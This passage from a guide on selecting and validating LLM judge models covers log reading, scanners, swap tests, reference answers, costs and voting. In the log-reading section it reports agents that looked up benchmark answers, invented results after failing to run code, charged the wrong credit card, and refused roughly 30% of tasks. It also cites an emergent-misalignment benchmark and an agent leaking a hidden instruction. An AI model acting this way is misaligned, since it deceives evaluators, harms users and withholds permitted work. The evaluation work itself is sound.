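The totals suggest that 40% of Birch's checklists and 19% of Cedar's are faulty. Both figures are too high, because the readers sampled less than a third of the largest group, which also had the fewest faults. To correct this, each group has to count in proportion to its real size:

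share = Σ (N_h / N) × (f_h / n_h)

Here N is the total number of items, N_h is the number in group h, n_h is the number read and f_h is the number with faulty checklists. The corrected shares are 35% for Birch and 14% for Cedar.

The margin of error has two parts. One reflects the limited number of items in the test, and the other reflects the logs that nobody read:

V = p(1 − p)/N + Σ (N_h/N)² × p_h(1 − p_h) × (1/n_h − 1/N_h)

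Here p is the corrected share and p_h is the share in group h. The approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96√V, which gives 23% to 47% for Birch and 6% to 23% for Cedar.

Since both models wrote checklists for the same items, the readers can also compare them item by item. Suppose only Birch's checklist was faulty on 22 of the items they read, and only Cedar's was faulty on 6. McNemar's test then gives a p-value of about 0.004. The same test on the verdicts, where Birch alone was right 18 times and Cedar alone 12 times, gives 0.36. Chance could therefore easily explain Birch's lead in accuracy, but it probably doesn't explain why Birch's checklists were faulty more often.

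The corrected estimate is that about 71% of Birch's faulty checklists accompanied correct verdicts. Someone who read only the logs of Birch's 27 wrong verdicts would have found 15 faulty checklists, out of a total that was probably more than 50.

The fault rate for a later step needs a different denominator, the number of logs with no fault in the earlier steps. Suppose the first fault was in the evidence in 9 of Birch's logs and 13 of Cedar's. Birch had 45 logs with sound checklists and Cedar had 61, so the rates are nearly the same, at 20% and 21%. Cedar's count is higher mainly because more of its logs had sound checklists.

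### What log reading has found about actors

Several large studies have examined logs systematically. They cover actors doing tasks, so they don't measure how often judge models write bad checklists, but they do show what scores can miss and how reliable log reading is.

Kapoor and colleagues ran agents powered by nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. They then searched the logs with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to find behavior the user describes. On three benchmarks, about 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package. Some agents found the benchmark's answers online. Others invented plausible results after failing to run the code they were supposed to reproduce. In a customer service test, agents charged the wrong credit card.

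The logs also revealed a fault in the researchers' own setup. An agent that came with the customer service benchmark had real test questions among its practice examples. The researchers had spent about $1,000 on runs with that agent before they discovered this, and they had to throw out the results.

A finding can result from how a category is defined. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the tool found environmental barriers in 56.4% of failures and 2.3% of successes. But it counted a barrier only when the agent never gave a final answer, and those runs could hardly succeed. A builder could make the same mistake by defining a bad checklist as one that led to a wrong verdict.

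The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that logs can show why an agent failed, including when the cause was a bug or refusal that had little to do with its ability. Its researchers reviewed 6,390 logs in an earlier study, cited by Mohl and colleagues, and found that one model had used the submission tool to refuse roughly 30% of its tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues make the most general case for reading logs, using τ-Bench Airline as their main example. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. For example, some expected answers broke the airline's written policy, and some instructions to the simulated customer were unclear. Without those 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that agents completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

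Those averages imply that the agents scored about 1.6% on the 25 excluded tasks. Dropping half the tasks will nearly double any average if almost no agent passes the dropped ones reliably. The correction is fair if those tasks were faulty, but a score can't show whether they were.

They also answer the objection that better benchmarks would make log analysis unnecessary. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Another objection is that only outcomes matter, so a success by an unexpected route is still a success. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, where the shortcut may not work. An evaluator can likewise reach a correct verdict using a checklist that omits a requirement, if the actor happened to meet that requirement.

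The last objection is that reading long logs requires language models, which also need evaluating, and that the money might be better spent on more test runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behavior in a finished log is much easier than acting over thousands of steps, and that the model needs to read each log only a few times. Their reply is plausible, but it depends on how well models read logs.

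### Can a model read the logs?

Dubois and colleagues call any automated method for finding patterns in logs a scanner. The simplest kind searches for words. When they searched for refusals using the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they missed those worded differently. A word search works for parse errors, which a program records in a fixed form, but finding a missing requirement takes a language model or a person.

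Mohl and colleagues tested two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as scanners for four kinds of flaw in agent benchmarks. The table gives sensitivity (the share of flawed logs that the scanner flagged) and specificity (the share of sound logs that it did not flag). The last column gives precision, the share of flags that people confirmed, counting a log as flagged if either model flagged it.

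| Flaw | GPT-5.4: sensitivity, specificity | Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity, specificity | Either model: sensitivity | Either model: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor could see the answer | 70%, 84% | 42%, 95% | 75% | 37% |
| Unclear answer format | 25%, 97% | 45%, 89% | 61% | 30% |
| Easy to guess | 93%, 86% | 44%, 94% | 93% | 58% |
| Broken tools | 74%, 89% | 17%, 92% | 78% | 15% |

Neither model was reliably better. When both models searched for broken tools, only about one flag in seven was real, so the scanner is useful for finding logs to read but not for counting faults. The sensitivity figures are also rough. The figure for broken tools is based on 10 confirmed cases, and GPT-5.4's 74% sensitivity has an interval of 42% to 100%.

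Many of the false alarms came from missing context. One benchmark leaves software packages uninstalled because installing them is part of the task, and GPT-5.4 often labeled the missing packages a tool failure. In another benchmark, an agent talks with a simulated customer. GPT-5.4 mistook an order number in the conversation for a leaked answer, while Sonnet interpreted the setup correctly. A scanner for judge logs would need the task, the grading standard and a description of each module.

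The human labels also have a weakness, because the reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading the final test, which they couldn't do during development. They agreed with the scanners more often in the final test for seven of the eight pairings of model and flaw. Scanners usually do worse on new material than on the material their developers used to improve them, so seeing the output may have influenced the reviewers. But the final test also used different benchmarks, which could explain some of the change.

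Kapoor and colleagues checked Docent's flags by hand and confirmed 87% to 100% of them, depending on the behavior. They examined only runs that Docent had flagged, so these figures don't measure how much it missed. The 100% figure comes from only 31 flags, so the true precision for that behavior could still be about 89%.

In the τ-Bench study, GPT-5 found 92% of the faulty tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96%, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's were wrong. The researchers made their own list of faulty tasks after seeing an initial set of automated results, so it isn't a fully independent standard.

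To validate a scanner for judge logs, a builder can have people read random samples of flagged and unflagged logs without seeing the scanner's output. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 25 of each per benchmark. The builder then needs to correct the results for group size, as in the Birch and Cedar tally. In Mohl and colleagues' reviewed sample, GPT-5.4 had flagged 14 of the 20 logs with an unclear answer format, or 70%. After the correction, its sensitivity was 25%, because each reviewed unflagged log represented many unread ones.

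Dubois and colleagues recommend having the scanner explain its decision before giving a grade and quote the relevant part of the log, since scanners sometimes report things that aren't there. They also advise repeating the validation whenever the scanner model changes. Models may favor their own or similar models' output, so a scanner that compares GPT and Qwen judges should preferably come from neither family.

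### Time and reader bias

Reading logs by hand is practical when choosing between two judge models. The Birch and Cedar comparison involves 150 logs. If two readers each spent ten minutes on every log, they would need 50 hours in total. Reading only the tasks and checklists might take three minutes per log, or 15 hours in total, and would be enough to test a suspicion like the one about Qwen. Judge logs are also much shorter than actors' logs. Readers need the actor's log only to check the evidence, and can usually search it for the relevant passage and read the surrounding text.

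Scanners are more useful after the builder has chosen a model, when the evaluator is grading thousands of items a week and the builder wants to know which logs to open.

Hiding the models' names reduces bias but may not remove it, because readers may recognize a model by its habits, such as always writing twelve checks when the other writes five. The builder can put all the checklists in the same format, then ask the readers at the end to guess which model wrote each one. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, they can tell the models apart, and the builder should bring in a reader who doesn't know the models. That reader should also have no stake in the result, which rules out anyone who wrote the evaluator's prompts while testing them on one of the candidates.

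## How to choose, mix and replace judge models

In the log tally for the invented models Birch and Cedar, Birch gave slightly more correct verdicts but wrote faulty checklists more often. A builder could use either model as it is, keep Birch and improve its checklists, or have Cedar write the checklists and Birch do everything else.

### Ways to fix a failing step

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest fix, so it makes sense to try it first. It is most likely to work when both candidate models make the same mistake. If both penalize responses for omitting recommendations that nobody asked for, unclear instructions are the likely cause. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that weaker models are more sensitive to prompt wording. A small judge may therefore gain more from a rewrite, but its builder also has to retest it after even minor edits.

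If better instructions don't help, people can write the checklists. Human checklists greatly improved verdicts in earlier tests, but someone has to write one for every task. People can do that for a benchmark with 50 fixed tasks, but not for an evaluator that receives new tasks every hour. Reference answers help when the judge model identifies what to check but can't determine the correct answer, though they also have to be written for every task.

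Using a different model for one step makes sense when that model's logs show clearly fewer faults at that step. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested the check-answering step alone, by giving judges ready-made checks and scoring only their answers. On research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B had a balanced accuracy of 88.1%, not far below GPT-5.4's 91.4%. On coding agents' logs, which averaged 49,400 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B scored 71.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%. A builder could reasonably use Qwen3.5-9B for reports and GPT-5.4 for coding logs. Accuracy also varied with the type of check. On the coding logs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on checks about planning and 72.1% on checks about tool use.

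In a condensed example from the same paper, a user asks a coding agent for a secret payment key. The agent refuses, but its refusal reveals a hidden rule from its instructions. The check is whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing those instructions, and the judge wrongly answers yes. The check is sound and the judge's input contains the evidence, so a better checklist writer wouldn't help. The builder needs a new prompt or a different model for the answering step.

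Changing the model at every step is the best option when faults appear at several of them. One model is also easier to maintain than three, since each model has its own price, versions and shutdown date.

### The swap test

A swap test changes the model in one module and keeps everything else fixed. It requires an evaluator that makes a separate model call for each step. Bhonsle and colleagues built their check-answering module this way and gave each step that classifies the checks its own settings.

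To test the checklists, the builder runs Birch throughout and stores the output of every step. The builder then replaces only the stored checklists with Cedar's, and Birch repeats the later steps. The prompts, the actor's logs and the human verdicts stay the same. Doing this in both directions gives four results, which are invented here like the models:

| Checklists by | Later steps by | Correct verdicts out of 150 |
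|---|---|---|
| Birch | Birch | 123 (82%) |
| Cedar | Birch | 132 (88%) |
| Birch | Cedar | 111 (74%) |
| Cedar | Cedar | 117 (78%) |

Cedar's checklists add nine correct verdicts when Birch applies them and six when Cedar does. The builder needs both comparisons because a model may work best with checklists in its own style, in which case Cedar's checklists would help Cedar but not Birch.

Suppose the mixed evaluator was right and Birch wrong on 15 items, and the reverse was true on 6. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.08, so the gain could still be luck, and the builder should confirm it on new items. Running the unchanged evaluator twice also helps, because it shows how many verdicts change without a swap. If 20 of Birch's verdicts change between those runs, 21 changes after a swap are little evidence that the new model judges differently.

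A builder can also replace a module's output with human work. If human-written checklists raise Birch only from 82% to 84%, a better checklist model is unlikely to help much more, and most of the errors come from elsewhere.

### When the judge can't answer the question itself

A judge model that doesn't know where Kuznetzov's specimens are will struggle to grade the answer "St. Petersburg", however good its checklist is. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025, revised April 2026) measured how much this matters. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three people marked each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges.

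The researchers knew which questions each judge could answer, so they calculated its kappa separately for the questions it got right and the ones it got wrong. The table shows these kappas for three of the judges when grading one answer at a time.

| Judge model | Its own answer was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
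| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, all three judges graded little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A human reference fixed most of this. The rows cover different questions, so GPT-4o's 0.81 doesn't mean it grades hard questions better than easy ones. The researchers also left out the 14% of answers on which the human graders reached no clear consensus, so agreement on ordinary work would probably be lower.

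A weaker judge with good references can beat a stronger one without them. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.54 and 0.56 with human references, while GPT-4o scored 0.46 and 0.16 with none. Qwen's advantage was less consistent when the judges compared two answers. It scored 0.78 on the questions it could answer, the same as GPT-4o without references, and 0.63 against GPT-4o's 0.30 on the questions each model got wrong. Both models are old, but giving the current judge reference answers is worth trying before paying for a stronger one.

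A model can write the references, but someone has to check them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, and 0.46 with no reference. With references that people had deliberately made wrong, it fell to 0.21. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references supplied with the MT-Bench questions were incorrect or had invalid reasoning.

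Writing reference answers from scratch is slow. Each finance question and its answer took about an hour to create, clean and verify, so 150 similar items would take about 150 hours. Checking a model's draft answers should usually be quicker.

### Two published selections

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) needed a judge for 1,100 finance and law tasks with 19,356 expert-written criteria. Three candidate judges and two experts marked whether answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks met each criterion.

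| Grader | Average kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |
| The other expert | 0.589 |

The comparison with people is fair because it measures both the models and the experts against individual experts instead of a pooled label. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored about the same as the experts and each other, so Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini because it cost less. That was a sensible tiebreaker, although the table gives no confidence intervals. A remaining concern is that OpenAI makes both o4-mini and GPT-5, one of the top models on the benchmark.

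Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (November 2026) describe a more elaborate way of choosing judges in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Their benchmark measures emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. They wanted one open-weight judge and one proprietary judge from different families, and they set the requirements before testing any candidates.

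Each judge had to return the probabilities of its possible first tokens, because the benchmark calculates a score from them:

score = Σ t × p(t) / Σ p(t)

A judge's score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability it gives each one. A judge that gives a probability of 60% to a score of 20 and 40% to a score of 30 therefore produces a score of 24. Judges had to return these probabilities and work without reasoning, and they couldn't be among the models under test. These rules eliminated all 12 GPT-5 and GPT-6 models on the candidate list. Some returned no probabilities, and the others returned at most five, which sometimes wasn't enough to distinguish a refusal from a score. The newest models can therefore be unsuitable for reasons unrelated to how well they judge.

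The researchers tested the eight remaining candidates against human labels, and Llama-3.1-70B had the highest kappa, at 0.740. Among the proprietary models, GPT-4.1 scored 0.678 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.624. To see how reliable the gap between the two GPT models was, they ran a paired bootstrap on 184 responses. This method draws 184 responses at random from the set, allowing duplicates, calculates the difference in kappa, and repeats the process many times. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.050 to +0.166. Since it included zero, they chose GPT-4.1 mini, which cost a fifth as much. GPT-4.1 could still be better by as much as 0.166, but the saving allowed both judges to grade every response instead of a sample.

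Some of the labeled responses came from other Llama models, so Domingues and colleagues also tested whether Llama favored responses from its own family. On responses from outside the most common family, Llama's agreement with people fell by 0.103, compared with 0.043 for GPT-4.1 mini and more than 0.28 for two other candidates. The researchers found no clear evidence of favoritism. A small amount is possible, since Llama's drop was more than twice GPT-4.1 mini's.

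On held-out test items, the two judges were almost equal, with average kappas of 0.59 for Llama and 0.60 for GPT-4.1 mini. Llama had led in the selection data, but those figures aren't directly comparable with the test average, which gives each type of behavior equal weight. Averaging the two judges' scores didn't improve agreement, with a kappa of 0.729 against 0.740 for Llama alone. The second judge was still useful as a check, because both judges put the eight tested models in the same order, so the ranking doesn't depend on one company's model.

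### What 10,000 gradings cost

If one complete grading uses 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens across all its steps, 10,000 gradings use 200 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens. The table uses the November 2026 prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, with OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Luna. Batch jobs, which suit work that can wait, cost half the standard rate, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

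| Judge model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 10,000 gradings | At half price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $2,400 | $1,200 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $600 | $300 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $30 | $15 |

Reasoning counts as output, so 5,000 extra tokens of it per grading would add $2,000 to Astra's standard bill.

The design of the evaluator can matter as much as the model. If a judge using GPT-6.2 Sol rereads a whole 49,400-token coding log for each of ten checks, the input alone would cost $9,880 for 10,000 gradings. Putting all ten checks in one call would be cheaper, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that this reduces accuracy. Prompt caching lowers the cost while keeping the checks separate. If the log comes first in the prompt, the service can store it after the first check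 and charge a twentieth of the normal input price to reuse it in each of the next nine. Including the charge for storing the log, the total is about $1,680.

An open-weight model needs hardware. At the precision Domingues and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-70B takes two bytes per parameter, or 140 GB for the weights alone, so it needs at least two 80 GB graphics processors. Assuming each rents for $3 an hour and the job takes 20 hours, the job costs $120. A builder should measure the actual speed on real logs. Keeping both processors on for a 30-day month would cost $4,320, regardless of how much grading they did.

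*Think Before You Act* (2026) estimated that judges that check an agent's actions while it works cost $20 to $40 per 10,000 tasks with open-weight language models and $127 to $231 with proprietary ones. On telecom tasks, smaller versions of the paper's own judge often matched or beat the 27-billion-parameter version.

These comparisons go out of date quickly. In July, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens, amid competition from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. GPT-6 Luna now costs half that.

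### Versions, confidentiality and training

Both published selections relied on a proprietary judge whose shutdown date is less than a year after the benchmark appeared. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of October 23, 2026 for o4-mini, which PRBench uses, and January 14, 2027 for GPT-4.1 mini, about two months after the benchmark that uses it. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but it dates the GPT-4.1 mini notice to October 14, three months before the shutdown.

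OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. It may not work for the misalignment benchmark, because Domingues and colleagues found that the larger GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for token probabilities. Their Llama judge will keep working as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights and the software that runs them. This is a strong reason to choose an open-weight judge when scores have to stay comparable for years.

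Confidentiality depends on where the model runs. If an open-weight model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the actor's logs, just as the provider of a proprietary model would. A builder with private data in those logs has to remove it first or run the judge in-house. If the only requirement is that data stay in a certain region, a service may meet it. OpenAI charges 10% extra for regional processing with its recent models.

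Licenses can differ between sizes of the same model. Alibaba released most open-weight sizes of Qwen 2.5 under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, but the 3B and 72B versions have their own terms. The terms of proprietary services often restrict the use of outputs to train competing models. A builder who plans to train a small judge on a larger model's verdicts should read the larger model's terms first.

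Builders who want to train a judge on their own graded examples now mostly need an open-weight model, at least if they are OpenAI customers. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing users can't start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. A fine-tuned model also shuts down when its base model does, so the builder loses the training too.

### What happens when the judge changes

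Replacing the judge can change an actor's scores even if the actor stays the same. Suppose 60% of an actor's work deserves to pass. A judge with 95% recall and 80% specificity passes 65% of the work. A replacement with 90% recall and 95% specificity passes only 56%. The actor's pass rate falls by 9 points even though the new judge is more accurate (92%, up from 89%).

Replacing a judge model with a newer release doesn't always improve accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, on three sets of paired answers. No release was reliably better than the one before it, and accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 points. MiniMax designed the series around agent work, so a new release could improve at that work without getting better at judging.

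Larger judges did better only at the bottom of the size range. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, from 46.3% to 61.7%, and produced a smaller gain on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. Of 18 tests, only these 2 stayed significant after a Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. Without a correction, 18 independent tests of equally good judges would have a 60% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

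The newest release can also be more sensitive to answer order than earlier ones. MiniMax M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the answers swapped places, the highest rate among the four MiniMax releases. The lowest rate was 11.7%.

### Votes and debates

Instead of relying on a single verdict, a builder can ask several judges, or one judge several times, and take a majority vote. This works well if the errors are unrelated. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time.

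Yang and colleagues found that errors are far from unrelated. When they sampled the same judge repeatedly on LLMBar, the correlation between errors, ρ, was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. To predict a jury's accuracy, they treat a judge's chance of being right, q, as varying from item to item:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's average accuracy. The majority of three votes is right with an average probability of E[3q² − 2q³]. With p = 0.80 and ρ = 0.70, this comes to 80.5%, so running the judge three times instead of once adds half a point. The voting model's median error on real juries is under one point, compared with 8 to 9 points for the formula that assumes independence. Five votes raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to only 48.2%.

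Juries of different models also did worse than they would if their errors were independent. Voting can still help a little, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that extra votes brought useful but diminishing returns. The builder should measure ρ, the correlation between judges' errors, on a small set of examples before adding more votes.

The case for having judges debate is weak, despite a large reported gain. Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges argue for up to three rounds, and when Qwen3-1.7B debated the stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But their program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and it kept the previous verdict when it couldn't read a later one. Some of the gain could therefore come from replacing default answers with real ones. Because the program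 didn't save the raw responses or count the failures, nobody can tell how much without rerunning the experiment. Even if the reported scores are taken at face value, Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% together, slightly less than the 90.0% GLM-5.1 scored alone.

### A retest for every change of model

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before switching. An evaluator needs a few more steps:

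1. Keep about 150 human-graded items for comparisons, and add new ones each time so that the prompts don't gradually fit the old set.
2. Run the old model on all of them before its shutdown date, and save the output of every step.
3. Run the new model with the same prompts. Count unreadable outputs and fallback answers before looking at any scores.
4. Compare recall, specificity and the items that only one model got right. If there are several candidates, correct for the number of tests.
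5. Have people read a sample of both models' checklists without knowing which model wrote them, and code the faults as before.
6. Repeat the tests for irrelevant cues, such as padding an answer with empty text or swapping the order of a pair.
7. Grade some recent work with both models. If the pass rates differ, regrade the older work or start a new series of scores.

If the new model fails only one of these tests, the builder can go back to the repairs for a single step.

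| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Both candidates make the same mistake at one step | Rewrite that step's prompt |
| Checklists stay faulty and the tasks are fixed | Have people write the checklists |
| The checks are sound but the judge lacks the facts | Supply verified reference answers |
| A swap test shows that another model does one step better | Use that model for that step only |
| Faults remain at several steps | Change the model throughout |
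| Scores and logs show no clear difference | Choose by cost |
| The actor's logs must stay in-house | Run an open-weight model locally |
| Scores must stay comparable for years | Use an open-weight model and keep a copy of the weights |
| A jury's members make the same errors | Pay for one better judge instead of more votes |
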